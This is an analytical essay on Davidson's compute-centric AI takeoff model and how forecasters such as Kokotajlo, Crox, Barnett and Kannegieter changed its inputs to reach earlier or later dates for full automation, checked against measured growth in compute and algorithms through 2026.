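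Research needs far fewer workers than the whole economy, so AI could take it over even earlier. If the rate of exchange stayed the same, a training run of 1e32 FLOP would be 10,000 times too small for AGI, but its computers could still do the work of about 100,000 AGIs. Davidson guesses that about 20,000 good researchers work on AI algorithms. By this arithmetic, AI could do all of their work while it can do only a fifth of the economy's tasks. That seems implausible, since an AI that lacks a skill may not produce a single good attempt even in a large number of tries. The cap rules out such results in the model.

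The rate at which extra running time can make up for less training compute is very uncertain. In the example above, Davidson's AI needs 100 times the running time to make up for a hundredfold shortfall in training. In another of his examples, the same increase makes up for only a tenfold shortfall. OpenAI found that 100 attempts at mathematics problems helped as much as a model 30 times larger, which suggests a better rate. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, as Davidson assumes when he compares AI with brains, a model 30 times larger takes about 900 times as much compute to train.

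Including the exchange brings the best-guess arrival date forward by about five years. Lowering the compute needed for the last few tasks could not do this alone, because progress near the end of the best-guess simulation is so fast that even 3 OOMs take a few years at most. The exchange must also help AI pass earlier thresholds, including wake-up, while the largest training run is still growing slowly. At the Bio Anchors rates of 0.26 to 0.36 OOMs a year, five years of growth amount to 1.3 to 1.8 OOMs, which is within Davidson's range of 1 to 3 OOMs for the saving.

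This probably explains why the input ranks last for duration. If longer running time lowers the compute needed for 20% of tasks about as much as for 100%, takeoff starts and ends earlier and lasts about as long as before.

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024 and reported that it solved 74% of problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. Its previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Using 1,000 times as much runtime compute therefore cut the share of unsolved problems from 26% to 7%.

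These results show that the exchange works and that its benefits continue over a wide range, but they do not determine what cap to use in the FTM. OpenAI did not report how much more training compute would have produced the same scores. The jump from 12% to 74% also combines the effect of longer thinking with the effect of the extra training that taught o1 to do it. Choosing among 1,000 attempts works only if something can recognise the good ones, which is easier for an exam answer than for a business plan. The right cap probably differs widely between tasks, but the FTM has a single setting.

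### Why the order would be different for dates

The inputs would rank differently by their effect on the arrival date. Running time, which ranks last for duration, moves the best-guess date by about five years, roughly as much as widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 6. The penalty for parallel research ranks third for duration but probably changes the date much less.

How much an input moves the date or the duration depends largely on when it takes effect. The bottleneck setting works mainly during takeoff, after AI has started to do a substantial part of the research. Takeoff lasts five years in the best-guess run, so an input that had no effect before takeoff could bring the date forward by at most five years. In practice the change would be much smaller, since no setting makes takeoff instantaneous. But bringing the date forward by even two years would shorten the duration by 40%.

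Davidson says that assuming faster software progress before takeoff would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. He assumed that algorithms for AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular fields show a doubling every one to two years, and Epoch AI has estimated 10 months for image recognition. Davidson thinks that progress on language models has been at least as fast.

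The date moves so much because the difference compounds over all the years before takeoff. Algorithms become 16 times as efficient in ten years if their efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and about 1,000 times as efficient if it doubles every year. The faster trend therefore adds 1.8 OOMs of effective compute over those ten years. Even with the faster software, the largest training run would take three to four years to grow by that much if everything else grew at the Bio Anchors rates.

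## How users changed the inputs and got earlier dates

Most people who published their own runs of the FTM got earlier dates than Davidson did. The input they changed most was the AGI training requirement, which affects takeoff more than any other input and nobody can measure directly. Later users could also compare the model's default growth rates for AI's inputs with actual growth since 2022, which had been several times faster.

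### Kokotajlo's run

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote most of the description of the model in Davidson's January 2023 post. Four minutes after the post went up, he added a comment under *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* with instructions for reproducing his own forecast in the playground. Users were to load the best-guess settings and then make these changes:

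| Input | Default | Kokotajlo's value | Status | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP | Needed | His own median when thinking in terms of Bio Anchors |
| Returns to software R&D | 1.25 | 2.5 | Optional | Fits the evidence on past progress better |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | Optional | A lower requirement probably comes with a narrower gap |

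With all three changes, AI in the model automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Runaway growth, which Kokotajlo called the singularity, begins in mid-2028.

Kokotajlo had less choice about narrowing the gap than he suggested. With a requirement of 3e29 FLOP and the default gap of 4 OOMs, the curve relating compute to tasks would start at 3e23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run by 2022. AI would then have been able to do almost 9% of all cognitive tasks that year, worth more than $4 trillion. The widest gap that avoids this false result is about 3.3 OOMs. Kokotajlo's 2-OOM gap starts the curve at 3e26 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run of 2022.

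Davidson measured returns of 2.5 but halved them for the model's default. Kokotajlo used the measured value, which he thought was better regardless of the training requirement. After wake-up, algorithms become about 1.9 times as efficient each year with his value, compared with 1.4 times at the default.

The run is weak evidence for 2028 in particular. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story about how the next five years would go if AI arrived on his median date, and he already had a requirement of 3e29 in mind. When he put that number into the model, the result was close enough to the story that he was "tentatively making it canon". The match shows that his intuitions about growth resembled the model's, but nearly all of the difference between his date and Davidson's comes from the requirement.

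Kokotajlo's later forecasts estimate that requirement differently. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the group he later worked with, describes the FTM as one of a line of models that based their compute requirement on comparisons with the brain. The new model instead uses coding time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do without help. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The forecasters extrapolate this trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for that work. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter.

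### Safety researchers and the requirement

On 24 January 2023, the day after Kokotajlo's comment, Jacob Pfau gave his impression of his field in a comment on the same post. He believed that the middle 70% of safety researchers would put the requirement within 2 OOMs of 1e31 FLOP (1e29 to 1e33). Kokotajlo's value is near the bottom of that range, and Davidson's 1e36 is a thousand times the top. Pfau also thought that Open Philanthropy and the average funder expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did.

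If Pfau was right, Epoch AI's "aggressive" rerun, with a median requirement of about 1e31, is closer than the main analysis to what many safety researchers believed. People have used the rerun to check forecasts that seem too late.

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), researcher Matthew Barnett put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. In another forecast that year, he gave it only about a 2% chance before 2030. A commenter replied that the aggressive rerun gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030 and asked what explained the difference.

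The training requirement explained little of the difference between Barnett's forecast and the rerun's. His median requirement was about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, only ten times the rerun's. He also ran the model with 1e33 FLOP, to allow for full automation being harder than transformative AI, and it projected that world output would be growing by more than 30% a year by about 2032. He then added roughly four years because he thought robots were still unimpressive. His main objection was that the model assumes no regulation, coordinated delay or war. Allowing for these and for errors in the model, he expected transformative AI in 20 to 30 years.

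The commenter thought this could not justify a number as low as 2%. If there was at least a 20% chance that nothing serious would hold AI back, multiplying that by the rerun's 28% would still give more than 5%. In the commenter's view, doubts about the model should also raise a probability that small. The commenter also thought robots were not clearly necessary, since AI could improve its own algorithms inside a few companies, where regulators would have less reason to intervene.

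Barnett accepted part of this and said he should probably have given the years before 2030 a probability of 3% to 6%. He raised the published figure to 5% and later to 18%. The second increase overstates his change of mind, because the tool he used to draw the distribution could not show a low probability before 2027 followed by a steep rise.

### Crox's revision with measured growth

Kokotajlo and Barnett's critic worked with growth rates that Davidson had chosen before anyone could check them. In 2025 John Crox replaced those rates with measurements. In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander calls the result a thorough report card on Davidson's model.

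Crox started from the playground's default date of 2040 and made two changes. He raised the growth of effective compute in the largest training run from the model's rate of about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's estimates that physical FLOP grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. He also lowered the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, because he thought the AI of 2024 could already do a small part of AI research.

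| Settings | AI could automate all tasks |
|---|---|
| Playground defaults | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox attributes about half of the eleven-year shift to faster growth, but that share depends on the order of the changes. Faster growth removes about five years if it comes first but only about three if the requirement has already fallen, because fewer orders of magnitude are left to cross. The lower requirement removes the other six to eight. So growth, which is measured, accounts for between a quarter and a half of the shift, and the requirement, which is a guess, accounts for the rest.

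Alexander's account gives the measurements too much credit. He writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, and that correcting the growth of compute and algorithms was enough to fix the forecast. Crox got late 2034 with those corrections alone, and had to lower the compute requirement for AGI to reach 2030 or earlier. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander, similarly argues that estimating the compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong in her report.

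Crox also estimated that "crunch time", his term for the period from society's wake-up to full automation, lasts two to three years with his changes and about four without them. In the updated run, AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks in 2026, ten years earlier than with the defaults.

### How he entered the new rates

The FTM has no setting for the growth of effective compute, so Crox had to set the components of that growth to match the measured rate. He raised the yearly growth in the share of the world's chips used for the largest run from 0.5475 to 1.5, and growth in chip research inputs from 0.01 to 0.14. For algorithms, he kept the returns at 1.25 and set research inputs to grow by 1.4 a year. He read this as 140%, or 2.4-fold, which gives the measured threefold improvement because 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3.

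That reading may be wrong. The playground's default growth in the share of chips after wake-up is 1.1, which is the continuous rate for a threefold yearly increase. Davidson also calculates in continuous rates. If the code treats every growth rate as continuous, a setting of 1.4 makes research inputs grow fourfold each year and algorithms improve nearly sixfold, about twice as fast as Epoch AI measured. Both of Crox's dates with faster growth would then be too early.

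He left the growth of world chip spending unchanged. He argued that the AI boom had not noticeably raised world chip production at the time, so developers must have been using a larger share of existing output. The distinction matters because the model caps that share but lets production keep growing.

### The defaults beside the measurements

By late 2026 there was also evidence on production. The table compares the FTM's default yearly growth rates with the closest measurements. The first three defaults are for the years before wake-up, and the last two are for the first years after it.

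| Quantity | Growth per year in the FTM | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical FLOP in the largest training run | about 2-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute in the largest run | about 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |
| World spending on chips | 1.25-fold | about 2-fold (Nvidia's revenue only) |
| Computing power of chips sold | about 1.6-fold (all chips) | about 2.5-fold (AI chips only) |

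The Nvidia figure is from Xinhua, which reported in November 2026, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, that the company's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. The model's 22% continuous growth, or about 1.25-fold a year, is much lower, but it covers everything the world spends on chips, while Nvidia is one company that sells mostly to AI data centers. Some of Nvidia's growth probably came from customers who would otherwise have bought other kinds of chips, and some may have come from higher prices. AI chips were a small part of the world's chip spending in 2022, so spending on them could double every year for some time while the total grew much more slowly.

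Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This measure rises when chips improve, even if spending doesn't. Crox's figures have chips becoming 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. Dividing by that improvement gives growth in AI chip spending of about 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year, still well above the model's rate.

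Both figures suggest that Crox attributed too much growth in the largest training run to one developer's rising share of chips and too little to chip production. Neither measures the largest training run itself, which can grow faster than chip sales as long as one developer keeps taking a larger share. The difference matters little for takeoff, at least in his version of the model. When he raised the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year (before adding growth in the world economy), takeoff shortened by only about four months.

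Annual doubling also cannot last long. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to about $460 billion a year. The model caps spending on computation at a tenth of world output, or about $10 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue alone would reach that in under five years if it kept doubling annually.

### Why the default for algorithms was so low

Davidson's model was furthest off on algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares an expected improvement of about 30% a year with a measured 200%, and finds that Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. His totals for growth in effective compute, 3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold measured, differ slightly from Crox's. On Alexander's numbers, algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall.

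He traces the error to Cotra's main source, OpenAI's measurement of how far the computation needed to match an early image-recognition system had fallen. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task. Progress was much faster on the hardest tasks at the frontier, and later work found that measured rates vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Cotra then reduced the rate further, and Davidson followed her. Their adjustments were reasonable given what was known at the time, but turned out to be in the wrong direction.

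In 2023, Barnett's critic calculated that if algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year, the returns to software R&D should be about 3.5 instead of 1.25, which would bring the dates forward by about three years. Crox reached a faster rate of algorithmic progress by raising research inputs instead. Both methods fit the same past progress, but higher returns would speed up takeoff more than extra human researchers would, because they make each unit of research more valuable, including the research AI does.

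The threefold figure is shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers define the gain from a new technique as the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given ability. But a technique may save a different factor at each scale. Crox gives an example from David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed his post. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beats older designs at today's scale but does worse than them in small models, so measurements on small models would understate its value. Measurements can also overstate a gain, because the benefit of tuning the settings of one model may not carry over to the next.

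Comparing published models can also bias estimates of algorithmic progress. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, some of the gain from their algorithms looks like a gain from compute, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the best algorithms come from developers with little compute.

### How much depends on the 2.5% guess

To get his lower requirement, Crox guessed that AI systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated, partly from the prices companies charged for them, that these systems had used around 1e27 effective FLOP. Following Davidson's central values, he assumed that AI needs 6 OOMs more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 100%. Since 2.5% is about half an OOM above the 1% level, 5.5 OOMs remain.

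The evidence for 2.5% is indirect. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers given four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected near-term automation to come mainly from software engineering. Crox also made a rough check using pay. If AI could do 1% of the work of a researcher who costs $500,000 a year, the employer should be willing to pay a little over $400 a month for it, and Crox thought employers would probably pay more. None of this singles out 2.5%, and he says that values between 1% and 10% are plausible.

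Nobody can settle the question by counting tasks, because no one has a full list of them. Epoch AI has called for one, arguing that researchers otherwise extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small language model is very different from running five projects at once in a million-line codebase, and a rising benchmark score doesn't indicate how much of the second kind of work the benchmark covers.

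The table shows the requirement for different guesses. It starts from 1e27 effective FLOP and spreads the lower levels of automation evenly across the gap, as Crox does. Crox's own figure of 2e32 is slightly below the corresponding entry because some of his estimates for 2024 systems were nearer 5e26.

| Share of AI research tasks that 2024 AI could do | Gap of 4.5 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
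|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3e31 | 1e33 | 1e35 |
| 2.5% | 1e31 | 3e32 | 2e34 |
| 10% | 2e30 | 3e31 | 1e33 |

With the gap fixed at 6 OOMs, raising the guess from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement about thirtyfold, which is less than a year and a half of growth at 12-fold a year. So Crox is right that his result is fairly robust to the guess, but it is less robust to the gap. With the guess held at 2.5%, widening the gap from 4.5 to 8 OOMs raises the requirement more than a thousandfold. Making up that difference takes three years at 12-fold growth and eight at the model's original 2.5-fold.

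The method also uses a share of AI research tasks, 2.5%, to calculate the requirement for automating the whole economy. In the FTM, research is easier to automate than other work. If automating research takes a tenth as much compute, AI that does 2.5% of research tasks does a smaller share of the tasks in the whole economy. Crox's requirement for full automation should then be ten times higher, about 2e33.

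Putting 2e32 into the playground also makes AI automate tasks too early, because the playground's curve climbs quickly at the bottom, with only about a fourfold increase in compute between the start and the 5% mark. With a requirement of 2e32, AI trained with 1e27 effective FLOP does about 6% of the economy's tasks. That is the model's threshold for wake-up and corresponds to $3 trillion a year, far more than anyone was earning from AI in 2024. Similarly, Crox's run had AI doing about 20% of research tasks in 2025, which he called an artifact of the curve. This early automation probably makes late 2028 too early, because AI in the run starts helping with research too soon.

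### Three scenarios worked out in spreadsheets

Crox wanted finer control over each year than the playground allowed, so he calculated his scenarios in spreadsheets.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 AI could do | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100% | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Yearly growth in physical compute | stays at current rate | slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold |
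| Yearly gain from algorithms | stays at 3-fold | slows from 3-fold to about 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold throughout |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035 |

He describes the conservative case as an "AI winter" because developers would be spending far less than current trends suggest. In the central case, growth slows because training and running the leading models would otherwise cost close to $1 trillion by about 2030, which he thinks companies would pay only if AGI seemed very near. His headline date of 2030 is the mean, and it matches a simple average of the three scenarios. He doesn't assign them probabilities, so the average is only as reliable as his choice of scenarios.

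The spreadsheets leave out the feedback loops that distinguish the FTM from Bio Anchors, in which more capable AI brings in more investment and speeds up research on chips. Crox argues that AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation, so he adds the acceleration by hand at that point. He bases it on what he saw in the playground, where effective compute grows by 6 to 7 orders of magnitude within a year once AI can do all research.

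Each scenario needs this push to reach its requirement on time. In the aggressive case, two years of 12-fold annual growth from 1e27 gives about 1.4e29, less than a tenth of the roughly 2e30 that its assumptions imply. In the central case, Crox calculates that AI trained in 2029 without the push would have about 5e31 effective FLOP, a quarter of his requirement, although he considers that enough for nearly full automation. The conservative case depends on the push most, because its slower growth produces something like 1e31 by 2035, about 4 OOMs short of the 1e35 it needs. The scenario therefore assumes that AI that can do only part of the research will close this gap within about a year.

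That assumption is stronger than the FTM supports. In the model, at the central bottleneck setting, AI that does half of research increases research output at most eightfold, and growth becomes very steep only when AI can do nearly all of the research.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The central scenario includes predictions for the end of each year, so its early stages can be compared with events. Crox expected that by the end of 2025, AI with suitable tools would be able to do roughly 10% of AI research tasks. He also expected OpenAI to have released o4 but not o5, and Anthropic to have reached AI Safety Level 3, its label for models that need stronger safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards to a new model in May 2025. OpenAI released only a small version of o4 before moving to GPT-5.

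The scenario was less accurate on training compute. In Crox's run, the leading model of 2025 uses about ten times as much physical compute as GPT-4. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. AI still improved quickly, which the post attributes to models using more compute to answer each problem. Crox had said he did not cover this technique in depth. A reader of the post objected that the technique has limited room to grow, because running an AI for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

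If the largest runs grow more slowly than fourfold a year, dates based on 12-fold effective growth should move later. They might not move by much, since longer running time can make up for some of the missing training, a tradeoff that the FTM includes but Crox's spreadsheets do not.

AI's measured abilities grew faster in 2025 than training compute would suggest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that METR's time horizon doubled about every three and a half months that year, which is roughly elevenfold annual growth. By March 2026 its author had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, though these were tasks on which an AI can easily check its own work. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark collects similar evidence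 on coding. He accepts that every benchmark has flaws and bases his argument on the trend across all of them.

Crox forecast that by the end of 2026 AI could do at least 20% of AI research tasks, and elsewhere in the same post he gives 30% for cognitive work in general. Kokotajlo's run gives 32% for AI research in that year. Whether AI has reached 20% is disputed, and much of the disagreement arises because some research work is easier to check than the rest. Someone who looks at coding could defend a figure far above 20%, but it is much harder to score how well AI chooses which experiments to run or decides whether a surprising result is real.

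Crox also named 2026 as the year when most of society would wake up to AGI, with a surge of investment in chips, energy and AI companies. Nvidia's revenue fits that forecast well, but his cost estimate was too low. He expected developers to train the leading models of 2027 in data centers that cost about $10 billion. He agreed when a reader suggested that this would be an underestimate, and added that a single training run may account for only about 5% of a company's spending on computation. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, when OpenAI was spending about $7 billion a year on computing.

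The aggressive scenario's date was wrong, since 2026 is almost over and AI cannot yet do every cognitive task. Crox's warning signs for the scenario included mathematics and computer science papers in which AI had done most of the research, and such papers did start to appear in 2026.

The central scenario's final step, from AI automating 50% of research tasks at the end of 2027 to everything a year later, has not happened yet. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date for a comparable event. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly, and most of its 40 sample simulations reach 99% automation of AI research in the early to mid-2030s. Kokotajlo's 3e29 can be tested much sooner. If effective compute has grown 12-fold a year since late 2024, the largest training run will pass that level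 in early 2027.

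## Objections that point to later dates or a slower takeoff

Davidson's median takeoff was three years, but in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* he put about 40% on a takeoff of more than five years, mainly because AI may suit some tasks far better than others. AI memorises easily, works without sleep and learns fastest where a right answer is easy to recognise, so it could be able to do more than 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson suggests that people have already automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating everything. If AI automated a fifth of today's tasks over several decades, it might feel like ordinary progress.

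Critics who expect later dates have mostly objected to things the playground has no setting for, so they have published only a few runs of their own.

### Kannegieter's five arguments

In late 2023, Trent Kannegieter made five arguments for later dates in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. He accepts the model's central loop, in which better AI attracts investment and speeds up research, but thinks technical and political obstacles would slow it. He gives a number of years for only two of the arguments.

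| Argument | What it attacks in the FTM | Delay he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data will get worse | Effective compute has no term for data | Possibly years, no figure |
| Current AI cannot reason abstractly | Enough compute with 2020 algorithms would give AGI | Indeterminate |
| Automation will raise output less | Automating half of all tasks at least doubles output | No figure |
| Researchers will duplicate more work | The penalty for parallel research (λ) | 5 years |
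| China may invade Taiwan | An uninterrupted supply of advanced chips | 20 months |

Kannegieter worries that AI-written text is filling the web. He cites experiments in which models trained on other models' output lost the rarer parts of the original data. Copyright suits could also force developers to delete datasets, or the models trained on them. Some publishers already keep their articles out of training data. Powerful professions could win similar restrictions, especially in health care, which is 18% of US output.

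Davidson agreed about the direction of the effect but thought AI-generated data might end up better than random text from the internet. Events so far have supported his view. Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality text could run out by 2026, yet AI improved faster in 2025 than the growth of training compute would suggest. One reason is that developers now train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and can produce such problems in large numbers. The objection still has some force for work that no program can grade, such as treating an unusual patient.

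Kannegieter based his argument about reasoning on test results from 2023. The best program solved 31% of the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which require inferring a rule from a few examples, while people solved 84%. Models that had learned "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A". He thought overcoming these weaknesses would take one or two major breakthroughs, and that no amount of scaling would substitute for them.

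Later results have undercut this evidence. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of puzzles of the same kind in December 2024, using a great deal of computation on each puzzle. By 2026 AI was doing most of the work in some mathematics papers. Kannegieter may still have been right that the methods of 2020 were not enough, since reasoning models needed a new kind of training. But the new method arrived within about a year, and in the FTM it would count as software progress.

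His point about reliability has held up better. A company may refuse to let AI run a bank or a hospital unsupervised if it fails badly even once in a long while. Such refusals can delay the FTM's milestones as well as AI's actual use, because in the model AI can "readily" perform a task only if using it would be profitable, and it would not be if its rare mistakes cost more than the wages it saves.

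### Smaller gains from automation

In the FTM, AI that automates half of all tasks at least doubles output. Kannegieter expects a smaller gain, using 1.5 times as an illustration, because firms will often replace people with something slightly worse. In his example, a trader paid $100,000 a year brings a bank $150,000, while an algorithm with no salary brings in $140,000. The bank earns more by switching, although it produces less. Displaced workers may also fail to find equally productive jobs. He cites a study of American telephone operators in which those whose jobs were automated were ten times more likely to be in lower-paying work a decade later than those whose jobs survived.

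Davidson conceded that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic" but doubted that they mattered much. A rough calculation supports him. Automating half of all tasks over three years would add about 23 percentage points a year to economic growth if it doubled output, and about 14 if it raised output by half. The FTM adds growth in output to growth in chip spending, so the smaller increase would slow growth in chip spending by roughly 10 points a year, or 0.04 OOMs. The largest training run grows by about 0.8 OOMs a year during the best-guess takeoff, so losing 0.04 would lengthen a five-year takeoff by about three months.

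The loss would be larger if lower output also cut research budgets, or if AI did research worse than the people it replaced. Davidson also made an exception for slow adoption that delays wake-up, which could change the dates a good deal because investment would start growing quickly only later. Nobody can measure the gain yet, because the economy has not reached the necessary levels of automation.

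### The run that moved 2040 to 2045

Kannegieter argued for a much heavier penalty on added research effort than the default λ of 0.7 implies, citing Besiroglu's estimates of between 0.02 and 0.13 for machine learning. With λ at 0.1, doubling the effort gives only 1.07 times the progress, and full automation moved from 2040 to 2045 in the playground. This is the clearest example of a playground run with a later date than the default.

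Kannegieter also justifies a heavy penalty by arguing that inexperienced investors back hopeless projects during a boom, rival companies pursue the same invention, and the United States and China duplicate each other's work. A reader replied that most research sectors have rival firms and naive investors. Kannegieter agreed that he should have compared AI with other fields, though he still thought that a boom draws in more uninformed money. The same reader found that the change added two years with the playground's aggressive settings and three with the reader's own, and Kannegieter accepted that his five-year figure applies only to the best-guess settings.

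Davidson gave three reasons to discount the result:

- His growth rates for research describe how fast the number of capable people can rise. Estimates based on spending also include rising salaries, which make the penalty look heavier than it is.
- As a field grows, the average quality of its researchers falls, which is part of the penalty. Copies of an AI do not get worse as their number rises.
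- A heavy penalty makes fast thinking more valuable. At a λ of 0.7, one researcher thinking a thousand times as fast achieves about 8 times as much as a thousand ordinary researchers. At 0.1, the fast researcher achieves about 500 times as much.

The last of these is the most serious problem for Kannegieter's run, because it changes only λ and leaves out the compensating gain. The true delay is probably less than five years. Progress since 2023 doesn't show the value of λ, because higher returns to research would offset the effect of a heavier penalty.

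### War over Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Kannegieter estimated its lead over other manufacturers at about 20 months. If an invasion of Taiwan destroyed its factories, he reasoned, progress in chips would stop until a competitor caught up. He cited a forecasting site's estimates of a 30% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Multiplying these by 20 months gives an expected delay of six to eight months.

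The twenty-month figure may be too low if war comes, because it measures how far ahead TSMC's technology is, and replacing TSMC's output could take much longer. In the FTM, losing that output would reduce the number of chips added to the world's stock each year, which would limit both training and the number of AI copies that can run. Algorithms could still keep improving on existing chips, and one reader noted that new American factories should reduce the danger after the first five years.

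Kannegieter also cited an April 2023 survey of international relations scholars, who on average put the chance of a Chinese attack within a year at 24%. No attack came in that year. The argument still holds if an attack does happen, and the FTM cannot represent that risk.

### Why harder AGI can bring an earlier wake-up

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised the structure of the model instead of its inputs. Davidson commented on a draft. The essay raised the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and widened the effective FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 7, which kept the 20% mark at 1e32 FLOP. These changes represent the view of someone who has learned that the hardest tasks are harder than they thought, but nothing new about the easy ones.

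In the playground, wake-up then came about 2.5 years earlier. The essay traces this to the code, in which a wider gap also stretches the part of the curve below 20% and so makes the easiest tasks easier still. The author wrote an alternative curve that holds everything up to 20% fixed. The thresholds, in effective FLOP, work out as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Default settings | Harder AGI, Davidson's curve | Harder AGI, alternative curve |
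|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the curve | 1e30 | 3e28 | 1e30 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 5e30 | 5e29 | 5e30 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 | 5e36 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |

With Davidson's curve, the wake-up threshold falls tenfold. That matches the 2.5 years, since the largest run grows about 2.5-fold a year before wake-up.

Takeoff lasts about 8.6 years with Davidson's curve and 11 with the alternative one. The essay puts the default 20% mark at about 2036, so an 11-year takeoff would end in about 2047, seven years after the default date for full automation. With Davidson's curve, the early wake-up brings the 20% mark forward, and full automation would come between 2042 and 2045. Both estimates are rough sums from the essay's durations.

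Part of the 11 years comes from a choice unrelated to wake-up. The alternative curve puts the 50% mark at 5e36, fifty times higher than Davidson's, so AI takes longer to get from 20% to 50% and helps less with research. The author claims only that Davidson's curve contains assumptions most users will not notice, not that the alternative is right.

Starting from Kokotajlo's settings, the essay raises the AGI requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 FLOP and the gap from 2 OOMs to 5. With these changes, AI needs about three times as much compute to do 20% of tasks and over three thousand times as much to do all of them. Yet wake-up comes earlier, because its threshold falls from about 7e26 effective FLOP to 2e26.

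According to the essay, Davidson replies that the two parts of the curve should be related. If tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't apply to someone whose new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

The alternative curve can also give earlier dates than Davidson's. In another of the essay's cases, a technique turns AI that can do 20% of tasks into AGI almost at once, so the AGI requirement falls to about 1e32 and the gap nearly disappears. Davidson's curve then pushes every threshold up towards 1e32, which delays wake-up by three years, and it brings full automation forward by little more than a year. The alternative leaves wake-up unchanged and brings full automation forward by 3.4 years. The playground's dates for unusual gaps are therefore likely to be off by a few years in either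 direction.

### Whether a slower takeoff must mean an earlier date

The essay also disputes Davidson's conclusion that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. Widening the gap has this effect in the model if nothing else changes, but whatever makes the gap wide in reality might also change other inputs.

If AI proves hard to fit into partly automated work, the gap would be wide. The remaining human tasks might also hold research back more, and firms might buy only AI that is cheap to run, so long running times could not make up for less training. The author set the gap to 7 OOMs, changed the bottleneck setting ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and turned off the tradeoff between running time and training compute. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, although the essay gives no date. At the new ρ, AI that does half of research tasks can multiply research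 by at most about 3.5, compared with 8 before.

This is enough to show that the rule can fail, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Switching off the exchange may by itself account for most of the result, because the exchange brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. A 7-OOM gap below 1e36 also puts wake-up at about 5e26 effective FLOP. By Crox's estimate, the leading systems of late 2024 had already passed that level, and they were not doing $3 trillion of work a year.

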